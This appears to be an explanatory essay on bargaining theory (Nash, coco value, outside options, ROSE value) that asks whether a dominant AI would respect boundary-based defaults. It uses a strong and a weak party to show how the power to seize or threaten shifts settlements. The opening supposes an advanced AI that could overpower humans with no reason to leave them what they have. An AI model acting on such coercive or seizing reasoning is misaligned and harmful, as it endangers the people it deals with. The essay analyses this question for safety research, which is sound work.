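# Power asymmetry and whether a dominant AI would accept boundary-based defaults

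## What a boundary-based default is, and why unequal power is a problem for it

In bargaining theory, the disagreement point is the set of payoffs that the parties get if they reach no agreement. If a buyer and a seller cannot settle on the price of a house, the buyer keeps the money and the seller keeps the house. This fallback heavily influences what each side can expect from a deal, and the theory usually takes it as given. A boundary-based default is one proposal for what the fallback should be, in which each party keeps what is inside its own boundaries (its body, mind, territory and holdings) and the others leave it alone.

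In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, Andrew Critch (2022) suggested fixing the disagreement point this way. In his view, whether AI causes human extinction depends on whether boundaries hold around human bodies and minds, and around the territory and cyberspace that protect civilization. But an advanced AI might be a dominant agent, one that would almost certainly win a conflict with the others and lose little in doing so. Such an agent has no obvious reason to agree to leave the others what they have.

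### The bargaining problem

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash 1950) is the standard treatment of how two people settle on one of several ways to collaborate for mutual benefit. Nash assumes that both are highly rational, know each other's tastes and bargain with equal skill. He measures how much each person values each outcome with a utility function, a numerical scale of preference that also covers gambles. The scale has no natural zero, since adding a constant to every value leaves the preferences unchanged. Nash sets zero at the outcome where the two do not cooperate, so every other value is a gain or loss relative to that outcome.

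He then looks for a rule that selects one outcome from any set of feasible ones, and he places three conditions on it:

- The rule never selects an outcome if another feasible one would make both people better off.
- Removing options that the rule did not select does not change the selection.
- If the two people's positions are mirror images, they gain equally.

The only rule that satisfies all of these conditions is to choose the outcome with the largest product of the two gains. To prove this, we can rescale the utilities so that this outcome sits at (1, 1). No feasible outcome can then have gains that sum to more than 2, because a small step from (1, 1) towards it would raise the product above 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a large symmetric square with one edge along the line where the gains sum to 2. For the whole square, the first and last conditions require the rule to choose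 (1, 1). The actual feasible set is that square with some options removed, so any rule that satisfies all the conditions must choose (1, 1) there too.

Later writers usually show the disagreement point explicitly. In *Bargaining*, a chapter of university lecture notes, the parties choose payoffs v₁ and v₂ to maximise (v₁ − d₁)(v₂ − d₂), where d₁ and d₂ are their payoffs if they disagree. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, calls the disagreement point the "status quo". He also showed that replacing Nash's first condition with the requirement that each party do better than the status quo gives the same solution.

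In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter small possessions. Bill gives up his book, whip, ball and bat, and Jack gives up his pen, toy and knife. By the utilities Nash lists, Bill goes from 12 to 24 and Jack from 6 to 11. The starting values are what each already owns, so the fallback is boundary-based, though Nash never argues for it. It comes from an assumption on his first page that nothing one person does without the other's consent can affect the other's well-being, which means Bill cannot take Jack's pen without his consent.

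### A running case

A numerical example shows what happens when that assumption fails. A strong party holds 80 units and a weak party holds 20. If they work together, they create 10 more. The strong party can also try to seize the weak party's 20. The attempt succeeds with probability 0.95 and costs the strong party 2 units and the weak party 1, whether or not it succeeds. One unit is worth the same to either party however much that party holds, and the parties can transfer units freely, as with modest sums of money.

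Leaving seizure aside for now, we can take (80, 20) as the disagreement point. The parties have 110 to divide if they cooperate. Nash's rule maximises (x − 80)(90 − x), where x is the strong party's total. The maximum is at x = 85, so the weak party gets 25. Each gains 5, which agrees with Nash's remark that parties who can pay each other in money end up with the same money profit.

Whenever some division of the 110 would leave both parties better off than their fallbacks, the strong party receives 55 plus half the gap between those fallbacks. With fallbacks of 80 and 20, the gap is 60, so the strong party receives 85. It gains 1 unit for every 2 units the gap widens, whether its own fallback rises or the weak party's falls. A party that can change the fallbacks therefore has a motive to do so, even when the change only harms the other side.

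### Critch's proposal

Critch starts by noting that bargaining theory exists partly because game theory alone predicts so little. Results known as folk theorems show that a very large range of outcomes can be stable when players can make commitments or build reputations. Bargaining solutions narrow this range to one point, but both Nash's solution and its best-known alternative, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, require a constant disagreement point.

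In practice, the disagreement point is often not constant, because what a party gets without a deal can depend on what it did during the talks. If someone makes an unacceptable threat during a business negotiation, for example, the other side may go to the police instead of going home as it would after an ordinary failed negotiation. Nash saw this difficulty himself. His *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, published three years after his first paper, extended the theory to situations with threats.

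Critch answers that a constant fallback makes sense only where something protects it from what happens in the negotiation. People need a safe place to walk away to, and for many of them that place is home. Norms such as "mind your own business" and "don't threaten to attack people" simplify bargaining because they keep that place safe.

By a boundary he means something more definite than a norm. It is a layer that physically or cognitively separates a living system from its environment, and whose location is not wholly a matter of that system's own opinion. His examples run from cell membranes and skin to fences, network firewalls and national borders. If people on both sides can see where a boundary runs, it is a natural place to put the fallback. To find out whether it can actually serve as one, Critch asks a series of questions:

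1. Does a physical boundary already separate the parties, and is it strong?
2. If not, does a social convention protect it?
3. If not, would the parties have agreed to respect each other's boundaries behind a veil of ignorance, that is, before entering the interaction?

If the answer at any step is yes, there is a fallback. Critch labels this part of his post as research ideas, and it is a sketch with no model in which one party is much stronger than the other.

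In the running case, the physical boundary fails because the weak party's defences hold only one time in twenty. A convention might do better, but the weak party cannot uphold it alone. The remaining option is an agreement the parties would have made without knowing their positions. But the strong party now knows everything relevant, and Critch does not explain why it should honour a bargain it never made.

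Responding to the post, the researcher Jan Kulveit objected that biology-inspired work, such as Karl Friston's, had long treated boundaries as essential to living systems. Critch agreed and replied that his claim concerned economics and game theory. Vladimir Nesov's comment is more relevant to unequal power. He described a series of bargains. When talks that respect the parties' boundaries fail, the conflict escalates a step, and the parties can bargain again with tighter and less comfortable boundaries as the fallback. On this view, there are many possible boundary-based defaults, and a strong party may be able to choose which one applies.

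### The objection from power

When seizure is possible again, the strong party can expect 80 + 0.95 × 20 − 2 = 97 if it tries to take the 20, and the weak party can expect 0.05 × 20 − 1 = 0. The boundary-based deal offers the strong party 85, 12 less than it expects from an attack. If those are its only options and it cares only about its own units, it attacks. It has no need to grant the weak party its 20 as a starting point, because the weak party has the 20 only as long as the strong party leaves it there. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote that "with enough military force a country may not need to bargain" in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book on military strategy.

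The thought goes back to the eighteenth century. In *Of Justice*, David Hume traced justice entirely to its usefulness to society. He then imagined a species that lived among humans and could reason, but was so weak in body and mind that it could not resist them or make them feel its resentment. Hume thought people would be bound by humanity to treat these creatures gently, but would owe them nothing as a matter of justice. The creatures would have no property, because property rules restrain people only where a lack of restraint would cause those people trouble. Annette Baier, in *Hume on Resentment*, explains that the creatures' position is odd because they can obey, give up possessions and resent their low status, yet they neither take part in the conventions that create rights nor benefit from them.

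Hume's condition is strict, however, and he saw that people misjudge when it holds. He wrote that Europeans' superiority over Native Americans tempted them to imagine that the condition held and to throw off all restraint. He also thought that women, whom men in many nations had reduced to something like slavery, could commonly break the men's alliance against them by means other than force. The weak party in the running case does not quite meet the condition either, because it can impose a loss of 2, it wins occasionally, and the strong party cannot produce the extra 10 without it.

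Gentle treatment is separate from the default. A strong party that happens to care about the weak one may leave it 20, or give it 40. But then the amount depends on how much the strong party cares, and the weak party has no basis for objecting if that changes.

### Threats and seizure

The strong party can use its power to seize things or to make threats. Seizure is taking something because the taking itself benefits the taker. A threat is a conditional plan to harm another party, which the threatener would not want to carry out for its own sake. Schelling describes the difference as one between taking what you want and making someone give it to you. Taking by force works when the force is used, and depends on the opponent's strength. The power to hurt works through the opponent's wants and fears, and is most successful when the threatener never has to use it. *Insights from 'The Strategy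 of Conflict'*, a summary of another of Schelling's books, points out that successful threats use few resources because the threatener does not carry them out.

Suppose the strong party says, "Give me 15 or I will burn everything you have," and burning costs it 2 and brings in nothing. If the weak party refuses, the strong party would rather drop the matter than carry out the threat. Now suppose it says, "Give me 15 or I will take everything you have." In the running case, an attempt to take the 20 has an expected profit of 17, so a refusal gives the strong party no reason to back down. A reputation for never yielding to threats might help the weak party deter the first demand, but it would not make seizure less profitable.

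Schelling admits that one action can serve both purposes and that the difference is often in the intent. Raiding a village to make its people behave is coercion, while killing them because somebody wants their land is brute force, though the victims may suffer much the same. He also points out that force alone can accomplish only what requires no collaboration, which matters for the weak party. The strong party can seize the 20, but the 10 exists only if the weak party works, and to get that the strong party has to offer or threaten something.

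### What happens without a deal, and what each party would have alone

The disagreement point differs from the no-interaction baseline, which is what each party would have if the other did not exist. Negotiation textbooks make the two easy to confuse because they often describe a party's BATNA, or best alternative to a negotiated agreement, as the best it can do independently of the other side. Sebenius (2016), in *BATNAs in Negotiation*, argues that this is misleading when the parties will still deal with each other after a refusal. For example, when a dockworkers' union and the shippers on the same coast fail to agree, each side's position depends on what the other does next. Sebenius writes that negotiators should therefore ask what the full consequences of saying no will be. For a weak party facing a dominant one, those consequences may include an attack.

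The boundary-based default differs from both. Suppose 6 of the weak party's 20 units come from using a road that the strong party built. Without the strong party it would have 14, but its boundaries enclose 20. If the weak party had never existed, its land might have been empty and the strong party might now hold all 100 units. A strong party that asks only to be no worse off than in a world without the weak party could therefore justify taking everything.

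Starting from present holdings avoids guessing about worlds that never existed, but it also accepts the results of any past force. The philosopher David Gauthier tried to deal with this by requiring that bargaining start from a position free of coercion.

### What accepting the default can mean

A strong party that "accepts" the boundary-based default might be promising any of several things, and they come apart in the running case.

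Accepting a boundary-based default might only mean that the strong party will not take the weak party's 20 now. The strong party can still bargain very hard and insist that the terms of cooperation reflect the 97 it could expect from an attack, in which case the weak party keeps its 20 only until the talks begin.

The strong party might instead agree to measure gains from existing holdings. This commitment produces 85 and 25, and Critch's proposal requires it for the bargaining itself. The strong party treats its ability to seize as irrelevant to the terms, so it gets 12 units less than it could expect from attacking.

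Or the strong party might agree to stay bound later, when its situation has changed. Critch's argument also depends on this commitment, since a fallback that one side can revoke at will is not constant. The commitment is harder to secure than restraint during the talks. Suppose the parties cooperate once, divide the proceeds as agreed and expect no further joint work. The weak party now holds 25. If an attack has the same odds and costs as before, the strong party's expected profit from seizing the 25 is 0.95 × 25 − 2 = 21.75, compared with 17 before the deal.

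## Bargaining models in which force sets the terms

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash dropped his earlier assumption that neither person could affect the other without consent, and let each side choose what it would do to the other if talks failed. Those choices set the disagreement point, and economists call the result variable-threat bargaining. In the running case, it gives the strong party 103.5 of the 110 units, more than the 97 it could expect from an attack. A later group of models treats an attack as a way of leaving the talks and gives the strong party 97. Under both approaches, the weak party gets less than its original 20.

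### Nash's game with threats

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, quote a definition by the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. Threats are fixed if the situation itself determines what the players get without an agreement. They are variable if each player can choose among several ways to retaliate and can commit itself to one of them. Nash's 1953 game has variable threats, and it runs in three steps:

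1. Each party chooses a threat and binds itself to carry it out if there is no agreement.
2. The two threats together determine the disagreement point.
3. Each party states a demand. If the demands are compatible, each party gets what it asked for. If they are not, both parties carry out their threats.

The demands alone do little to determine the division. Suppose the parties are dividing 110, and the fallbacks are 80 for the strong party and 20 for the weak party. If the strong party demands 81 and the weak party demands 29, neither can do better by changing its demand alone. The same is true of every other division of the 110 that leaves both parties better off than their fallbacks.

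According to *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989), Nash solved this problem by supposing that the parties are slightly unsure how much there is to divide. A party that asks for one more unit then gets slightly more if there is a deal, but makes it slightly more likely that the demands exceed what is available and there is no deal. When the parties can transfer units freely, this added risk is the same whichever party asks for more. The party that would gain more from a deal loses more if there is none, so it asks for less, and the demands settle where both gain equally. As the uncertainty shrinks towards zero, the outcome approaches the bargaining solution from Nash's first paper.

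When the parties choose their threats, they know that the strong party will get half of the largest joint total plus half the gap between the fallbacks, and that the weak party will get half the total minus half the gap. Threats do not change the total, so the strong party chooses one to widen the gap and the weak party chooses one to narrow it.

This makes the choice of threats a zero-sum game, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. Every finite game of this kind has a minmax value, which one side can guarantee itself as a minimum and the other can hold it to as a maximum. Nash could therefore prove that his threat game has an equilibrium, and that all its equilibria lead to the same agreement. He also derived the same solution from a set of axioms.

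For the running case, we can compare three things the strong party might bind itself to do:

| If there is no deal, the strong party will | Fallbacks | Gap | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| leave the weak party alone | 80 and 20 | 60 | 85 and 25 |
| burn the weak party's holdings, at a cost of 2 | 78 and 0 | 78 | 94 and 16 |
| attack and try to seize them | 97 and 0 | 97 | 103.5 and 6.5 |

The strong party never burns or attacks in these cases, because the parties reach a deal. But threatening to burn gets it 9 units more than the boundary-based default does, even though burning would leave it worse off than doing nothing. In this game, a threat improves the threatener's deal if carrying it out would hurt the other side more than the threatener. Threatening to attack works even better for the strong party, because an attack would hurt the weak party and enrich the strong one.

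The weak party can choose a threat too. Suppose it can bind itself to destroy its own 20 units as soon as an attack begins. An attack would then leave the strong party with 78 units and the weak party with −1. The gap between them would shrink from 97 to 79, and the settlement would move to 94.5 for the strong party and 15.5 for the weak party. The weak party gains 9 units from this threat, as long as the commitment is binding.

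### Why the threats must bind

Binmore and colleagues define a commitment as an action that limits an agent's later choices in a way the agent cannot undo. They warn that Nash's conclusions are meaningful only if the threats are conditional commitments in this sense, and they share Schelling's doubts about how often anyone can make one. If a threat is not backed by a commitment, an opponent can dismiss it as bombast unless the threatener would want to carry it out after its demand had failed.

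A small example from Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, shows how much depends on this. One player chooses a row and the other a column:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 5 | 2, 4 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If neither player can make commitments, the first player picks the top row, because the bottom row gives both players 0. The second player picks left, so the first gets 1 and the second gets 5. If the first player can commit to playing the bottom row unless there is a deal, both fallbacks are 0, so the players split the best total of 6 equally and get 3 each. The second player gives up 2 units to avoid an outcome in which the first player would also have lost its only unit.

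The settlement also depends on how much carrying out a threat would hurt the player who makes it. If the first player loses 1 unit by playing the bottom row against left, Kohlberg and Neyman find that the settlement moves to 2.5 and 3.5. They consider this sensitivity an advantage of the approach Nash began over Lloyd Shapley's earlier way of valuing a position in a game. Shapley looked only at what each side could guarantee for itself, which is the same in both versions of the example, so his method gives 3.5 and 2.5 in both.

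A threat to seize depends less on commitment than a threat to burn, because the strong party gains from seizing. But suppose attacking is worth 97 to the strong party and the weak party offers it 98. The strong party would rather accept than attack. To threaten an attack unless it receives 103.5, it must have bound itself to attack even when offered 98. In Nash's game, the strong party's power to seize supports a demand for 97, and the remaining 6.5 comes from the commitment.

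### The coco value

Kalai and Kalai call the result the cooperative-competitive (coco) value and give a short way to calculate it. It applies when utility is transferable, meaning that the players can pay each other and a unit is worth the same to both. In any outcome, each player's payoff equals the average of the two payoffs, plus or minus half the difference between them. The players have the same interest in the average and opposite interests in the difference. So each player receives half the largest joint payoff, plus or minus half the minmax value of the zero-sum game in which they compete over the difference.

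In one of their examples, two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport, with a daily demand for 40 hot dogs, and a beach, with a daily demand for 100. If they pick the same place, they split its customers equally. The first vendor makes $1 on each hot dog and the second makes $2.

- The largest joint payoff is $240. They get it when the first vendor goes to the airport and earns $40, and the second goes to the beach and earns $200. Half of this is $120.
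- If both go to the beach, they earn $50 and $100, so the first vendor is $50 behind. It would be $160 behind if it moved to the airport. If the second vendor moved instead, it would lose its lead and fall $20 behind. Neither can improve its relative position, so the value of the difference game is −50.
- The first vendor therefore gets 120 − 25 = $95 and the second gets 120 + 25 = $145. They work in separate places, and the second vendor pays the first $55.

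Without an agreement, both vendors would go to the beach, so neither has to threaten to do anything it would not want to do. The running case uses the same arithmetic but has a more hostile fallback. The largest joint payoff is 110 and the value of the difference game is 97. The two sides get half of the first number plus or minus half of the second, which is 55 ± 48.5, or 103.5 and 6.5.

Other bargaining rules give the same lopsided result as Nash's. Kalai and Kalai point out that the solutions proposed by Howard Raiffa, by Selten, and by Ehud Kalai with Robert Rosenthal all agree with Nash's for two players with transferable utility. When the players can transfer utility one for one, each of these rules improves on a given pair of fallbacks by raising both payoffs by the same amount. Differences in how the rules trade one person's utility against another's therefore don't affect the outcome.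 Changing the rule for dividing the surplus will not help the weak party here unless the new rule also treats the fallbacks differently.

Kalai and Kalai recommend the coco value to arbitrators as efficient and fair. One of their axioms is that removing an option from a player can never raise that player's share, so an arbitrator who accepts it cannot penalise the strong party for being able to attack. In *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, Kalai and Kalai (2011) defend a similar axiom on the grounds that an arbitrator naturally rewards players for revealing more options, since this allows the largest total. This is a good reason to reward a vendor who knows of a third beach, but not to reward a strong party for its ability to attack, which does nothing to raise the total above 110. Rewarding that ability also gives a party a reason to acquire weapons just so that an arbitrator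 will take them into account. Other theorists have designed rules that prevent threats from having this influence.

Kalai and Kalai also state that the method requires players who are neutral towards risk and can make binding agreements with side payments. The running case meets these conditions by assumption. But a party that would die if it lost everything is unlikely to be neutral about a gamble over its last few units.

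### Threat power and larger groups

Threat power is different from wealth, and it can be hard to see. In *Cooperative Strategic Games*, an earlier version of their paper, Kohlberg and Neyman (2017) describe a game in which the two players seem equally placed. Each can guarantee itself 0, the set of possible payoffs is symmetrical, and the highest combined payoff is 3. But the first player has an option that leaves it exactly 1 unit ahead whatever the second player does, and the second player has no option that controls the gap this way. The solution therefore gives the first player 2 and the second player 1, instead of 1.5 each.

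In 1963, Harsanyi extended Nash's idea to any number of players. For each possible coalition, he considered the largest lead in total payoff that its members could guarantee in a contest against everyone else. This lead is the coalition's threat power. Kohlberg and Neyman showed that a player's share in Harsanyi's solution is the average threat power of the coalitions that could include that player, averaged first over coalitions of each size and then over the sizes.

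In their simplest application, one player, the spoiler, decides whether everybody receives 1 or everybody receives 0. Against a single opponent, this power is worth nothing, because using it would hurt the spoiler as much as the opponent. Against two opponents, the spoiler's payoff rises to 4/3 and each opponent's falls to 5/6. As the number of opponents grows, the spoiler's share approaches a quarter of the total output.

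Kohlberg and Neyman had in mind officials who approve building permits and similar work. If two officials must both approve, their combined share is about 42 percent of the output. If either can approve, their combined share is only about 8.5 percent, because neither can block the work alone. Penalties also reduce what an official gets. If the penalty for blocking is a fraction c of the lost output, the official's share is multiplied by (1 − c)², so a penalty of half the lost output removes three quarters of the share. A single strong party facing many weaker ones can therefore gain from a threat that would be useless against one of them, but it gains much less if someone else can supply what it withholds.

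### Force as a way of leaving the talks

In Nash's game, the parties commit themselves before they bargain, and then each makes one demand. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, instead studied bargainers who take turns making offers. In one model the parties want to agree because they are impatient, and in the other because the talks might break down. As either motive becomes very weak, the outcome approaches Nash's bargaining solution. The models also show more clearly what belongs in the disagreement point.

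In the simplest version, two players divide a dollar. One makes an offer, and the other either accepts it or refuses and makes the next offer one period later. Each values a dollar received next period at δ dollars now, where δ is slightly below 1. Let x be the share that the player making the offer can get. The other player could refuse, make the next offer and get x one period later, which is worth δx now, so the first must offer δx. The first keeps the rest, so x = 1 − δx, which gives x = 1/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.9, the player who makes the first offer gets about 53 cents. As the periods become shorter, δ approaches 1 and the division approaches an even split.

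In the running case, if each party keeps and uses its own holdings while the talks last, they divide only the extra 10 and reach the boundary-based default of 85 and 25. A more patient party can get more of the 10. If the strong party discounts the future at half the weak party's rate, it gets two thirds, and the weak party ends up with 23.3. If each side instead loses a fixed amount per round of talks, the side that loses less can take nearly all of the 10, but the weak party still ends up with at least its 20.

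An outside option is what a party can get by leaving the negotiation, as distinct from what it gets while talks continue. In the models that Binmore and colleagues survey, a player who has just refused an offer may leave. If leaving would bring that player less than staying, the other side can ignore the option, because the player has no reason to use it. If leaving would bring more, the other side has to match the option but need not offer anything beyond it.

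If the strong party's outside option is to attack, it will accept no less than 97, so it rejects the peaceful terms, which give it 85. The weak party therefore offers 97 and keeps 13. It would rather have its 20, but if it refuses, the strong party attacks and leaves it with 0. An attack would destroy or forgo 13 of the possible 110 units, and here the weak party keeps all 13 by avoiding one. In Nash's game the parties split that saving, so the weak party gets only 6.5.

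The losses from using force have very different effects in the two models. If the strong party loses c units by attacking, its payoff is 99 − c, which is less than the peaceful 85 once c exceeds 14.

| Cost of an attack to the strong party | Value of an attack to it | Settlement with binding threats | Settlement with force as an outside option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97 | 103.5 and 6.5 | 97 and 13 |
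| 10 | 89 | 99.5 and 10.5 | 89 and 21 |
| 14 | 85 | 97.5 and 12.5 | 85 and 25 |
| 25 | 74 | 92 and 18 | 85 and 25 |
| 39 | 60 | 85 and 25 | 85 and 25 |

At a cost of 25, an attack would leave the strong party 6 units worse off than doing nothing, but a binding threat to attack still earns it 92. The threat loses its value only at a cost of 39, when the attack would hurt the strong party as much as the weak one. A much lower cost of attack is therefore enough to protect the weak party if the strong party cannot bind itself to its threat.

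Even with the attack's cost still at 2, the floor would disappear if the attack's chance of success fell from 0.95 to below 0.35. It would also disappear if the parties could create more than 34 units together instead of 10, because half of that gain would then be worth more to the strong party than an attack.

Economists often use outside options as the disagreement point in Nash's formula. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) call this practice naive in *An outside option experiment*, and their results favoured the account in which an outside option only sets a floor on a player's payoff. In *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, Ray and Vohra (2024) derive a similar distinction from axioms. In their solution, the players subtract their disagreement payoffs before dividing the gains, while threats to leave only rule out some possible agreements.

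Ray and Vohra's model does not transfer directly to an attack, however, because a threat in their model concerns only what the departing side gets, not what happens to those it leaves behind. If the strong party could get 97 by leaving and the weak party could still keep its 20, satisfying both would take 117 units, and no deal would be possible. The 97 and 13 result is possible only because an attack also removes what the weak party could fall back on.

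The result also depends on when each party can leave. In face-to-face talks, a party hears an offer before it leaves, so the other side always has one last chance to persuade it to stay. Binmore and colleagues describe a variant by Avner Shaked in which a player can leave immediately after the other refuses its offer, as in a quick deal by telephone. The player can then present an offer as final, and Shaked found some equilibria in which the other side believes this and some in which it does not. A weak party that believed it would accept terms close to 0. Binmore and colleagues also found it worrying that Harsanyi and Selten had reached strikingly different conclusions about outside options in a related model.

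### Which model applies

The models differ most obviously in whether a party can bind itself. Nash's game is a reasonable description if the strong party can hand the decision to attack to a mechanism it cannot stop, and can prove this to the weak party. If the strong party can always reconsider, it will accept even an offer slightly above 97 when its only alternative is to attack.

The models also differ in what happens while the parties disagree. Binmore and colleagues illustrate this with a strike. The disagreement point in wage talks should be the income that the workers and the firm each receive while the strike lasts. The wage a worker could earn elsewhere is an outside option, and matters only if it is better than the deal on offer. For a weak party facing a strong one, peaceful holdings are the right disagreement point only if the strong party leaves the weak one alone during the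 talks. A blockade or a series of raids changes both sides' income during the talks, and so changes the disagreement point.

War can set the terms even when nobody threatens it. Suppose that every refused offer brings a small risk of accidental war, and that the parties lose nothing from delay itself. In the model with a risk of breakdown, the disagreement point is then the parties' payoffs from war, so they again settle on 103.5 and 6.5. If they also lose from delay, the disagreement point lies somewhere between their payoffs from peace and war. If the yearly rate of accidental war equals the parties' yearly discount rate, it lies halfway, at 88.5 and 10. The settlement would then be 94.25 and 15.75, unless the strong party could also attack on purpose and so insist on 97.

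If the parties can harm each other throughout the talks, the strong party may not need a true commitment. In *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, Abreu and Pearce (2007) analyse bargainers whose actions affect each other in every period until they sign an enforceable contract. If both players are fully rational, a very wide range of agreements can be stable. Abreu and Pearce therefore add a small probability that either player is a stubborn type, which announces a demand and how it will act while it waits, and sticks to both.

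A rational player can imitate a stubborn type. Each side then holds out, and the longer a player does so, the more likely it seems that the player really is stubborn. A player builds this reputation faster if it makes a moderate demand and, while waiting, hurts the other side without hurting itself much. If the initial probability of stubbornness is tiny, the side whose reputation grows more slowly almost always gives in at the very start. A player can secure nearly its payoff from Nash's threat game by demanding that payoff and carrying out Nash's threat until the other side concedes.

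This replaces the binding threat with a small doubt in the opponent's mind, which is much easier to create. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) finds that enforcing threats is a much smaller problem when the players interact repeatedly than in Nash's original game. This result requires that the players can sign enforceable contracts and that the possible stubborn types include one that follows Nash's advice. Without such contracts, a wide range of outcomes is stable again.

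Abreu and Pearce's argument also requires harm that continues while the parties talk, such as a blockade that the strong party can lift when the weak party signs. Seizing the 20 units in a single attack doesn't meet this requirement, because it ends the negotiation. A strong party that can only conquer, and cannot commit to doing so, is closer to the bargainer with an outside option, who gets 97.

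## Bargaining rules that give threats no weight

Under the coco value, threatening to burn the weak party's holdings earns the strong party 9 units more than the boundary-based default. Several writers have proposed rules or policies that would make such threats worthless. Some restore the settlement of 85 and 25 when burning is the only danger. They help the weak party much less when the strong party can seize the 20, because the strong party gains from seizure whether or not anyone gives in to the threat.

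### The axiom behind the coco value

In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, posted on the forum LessWrong, Diffractor objects that players who expect to settle on the coco value have a reason to invent ever nastier ways to hurt each other, to gain leverage in the negotiations. Suppose a player acquires an option that is worth nothing to it, but that its opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid. The option widens the gap between their fallbacks by $1,000, so the player can collect half of that, $500, for leaving the option unused.

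The coco value is the only rule that satisfies all of Kalai and Kalai's axioms. To get a different rule, Diffractor drops the axiom that gaining options can never lower a player's share. He argues from the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If one car was built without a steering wheel, any sensible opponent will swerve, and that car's driver does well. If the car had a wheel, the opponent could demand that its driver swerve some of the time, so the extra option would leave that driver worse off.

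Diffractor also shows where the axiom enters the argument for the coco value:

1. Suppose a player has only one move, the one that guarantees it the best position relative to its opponent. The opponent has a button that gives both players their coco values. A sensible opponent presses it.
2. Now give the player its other moves back. By the axiom, its share cannot fall.
3. Take the button away. The players can reach the same outcome in other ways, so nothing changes.
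4. The player therefore gets at least its coco value. The same argument works for the opponent, so each gets exactly that.

Diffractor rejects the step in which the player gets its other moves back. You might pay a great deal to someone forced by pure chance to hurt you, but it doesn't follow that you should pay as much to someone who could do something else.

### A fallback that both parties would stick to

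In Nash's game with threats, the strong party commits to burning only because it expects the weak party to make a deal. If talks sometimes failed, the strong party would wish it had committed to something else. Diffractor suggests accepting a fallback only if each party's action in it is the best reply to the other's. The parties then split the gains from a deal equally, as before.

In a Nash equilibrium, each party's strategy is a best reply to the other's. Diffractor prefers a broader concept, the correlated equilibrium, in which the parties can also follow a shared random signal. For example, a traffic light signals one driver to go and the other to stop, and neither gains by ignoring it. Computers can find correlated equilibria quickly, whereas finding Nash equilibria is computationally hard.

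If burning is the strong party's only weapon, this change gives the weak party its 9 units back. Without a deal, the strong party would leave the weak party alone, because it has 80 if it does and 78 if it burns. The fallback is therefore 80 for the strong party and 20 for the weak party, and the settlement is 85 and 25.

Diffractor admits two large problems with his proposal. First, most games have many correlated equilibria, and he has no principled way to choose among them. In Chicken, for example, either driver could be the one who swerves. Second, with more than two parties, it is unclear what a group could get without the others, because that depends on whether the outsiders cooperate, fight or act alone. He calls the proposal fairly dissatisfying and asks readers to treat the question as open.

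One comment on the post questions Diffractor's reason for dismissing extreme threats, which is that a party would not want to carry them out once talks had failed. But an updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning its own situation, so its preferences after talks fail do not by themselves determine whether it carries out a threat. In Chicken, such an agent can choose a policy of driving straight whenever bargaining breaks down, and arguably it should if that policy actually gets it the best result. On this view, the hostile fallback behind the coco value realistically describes what some agents would do.

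The same commenter points out that an equilibrium fallback gives agents a reason to change their preferences before they bargain. Suppose the strong party comes to enjoy burning things, and values that enjoyment at 3 units. Burning now leaves it with the equivalent of 81, so it would rather burn than do nothing. The fallback becomes 81 and 0, and the settlement moves from 85 and 25 to 95.5 and 14.5. The weak party loses 10.5 units because of a slight change in the strong party's tastes. The commenter did not consider this a very strong argument, since the scheme probably does not get agents to report their preferences honestly anyway.

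Another suggestion in the comments is to use as the fallback whatever happens when bargaining breaks down. Nobody observes the conflicts that the parties avoid, so the fallback would have to be based on cases in which talks failed. This would be realistic, but if those failures ended in conquest, the weak party would have to bargain with conquest as the fallback.

### The ROSE value

Diffractor later proposed the ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value, a rule in which a slight change in preferences has only a slight effect. In his first example, Bob can choose among several actions and Alice can only pay him. Bob's favourite action is worth $41 to him, but another would create more value for the two of them. Under the ROSE value, Bob takes the action with the largest joint value, and Alice pays him just enough to leave him with $41 and keeps the rest.

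In this case, no other division meets five conditions. Both players get at least what they can guarantee for themselves, and they leave no joint gains unused. Duplicate options make no difference, extra options never hurt Bob, and neither do buttons that only destroy value change the result. The proof is short:

1. Give Bob a button that pays him $41 and pays Alice the rest of the largest joint total. Remove any of his other actions that would leave Alice with less than the button does. Alice is now sure of at least what the button pays her, and Bob can secure $41. These amounts use up the whole total, so the players must get exactly this.
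2. Give Bob buttons that destroy value for either player. By assumption, nothing changes.
3. Return the actions that Bob lost. Each one is worse for Alice than the first button and no better for Bob. He could already produce the same result by pressing that button and destroying some value, so these actions are duplicates and nothing changes.
4. Take all the buttons away. Losing options cannot help Bob, so he gets at most $41. His favourite action still guarantees him $41, so he gets exactly that.

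The condition that extra options never hurt is the axiom Diffractor had dropped earlier. He considers it plausible here because Alice's only action is paying.

When both parties can act, the rule depends on how much each could extract from the other by moving first. Take one of a party's possible moves. The other party could reply in the way that makes the joint total as large as possible, or it could reply selfishly. The first party can get the better reply by paying the other slightly more than it would gain from being selfish. It then keeps the joint total minus the other's selfish payoff. The most that a party can keep in this way, across all its moves, is its extractable surplus. If T is the largest joint total and S₁ and S₂ are the two extractable surpluses, the first party's ROSE value is

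½T + ½(S₁ − S₂),

and the second party gets the rest of T.

To apply this to the running case, we have to say who receives the extra 10 before any side payments. Suppose each party receives 5, and the strong party can burn but not seize. If the strong party offers to work with the weak one, the joint total is 110 and the weak party can get 25, so the strong party can keep 85. If the strong party burns, the total is 78 and the weak party gets nothing, so the strong party can keep only 78. Its extractable surplus is the larger amount, 85, and the weak party's is 110 − 85 = 25. The strong party's ROSE value is half the joint total (55) plus half the difference between the two surpluses (half of 60), which again gives 85 for the strong party and 25 for the weak one.

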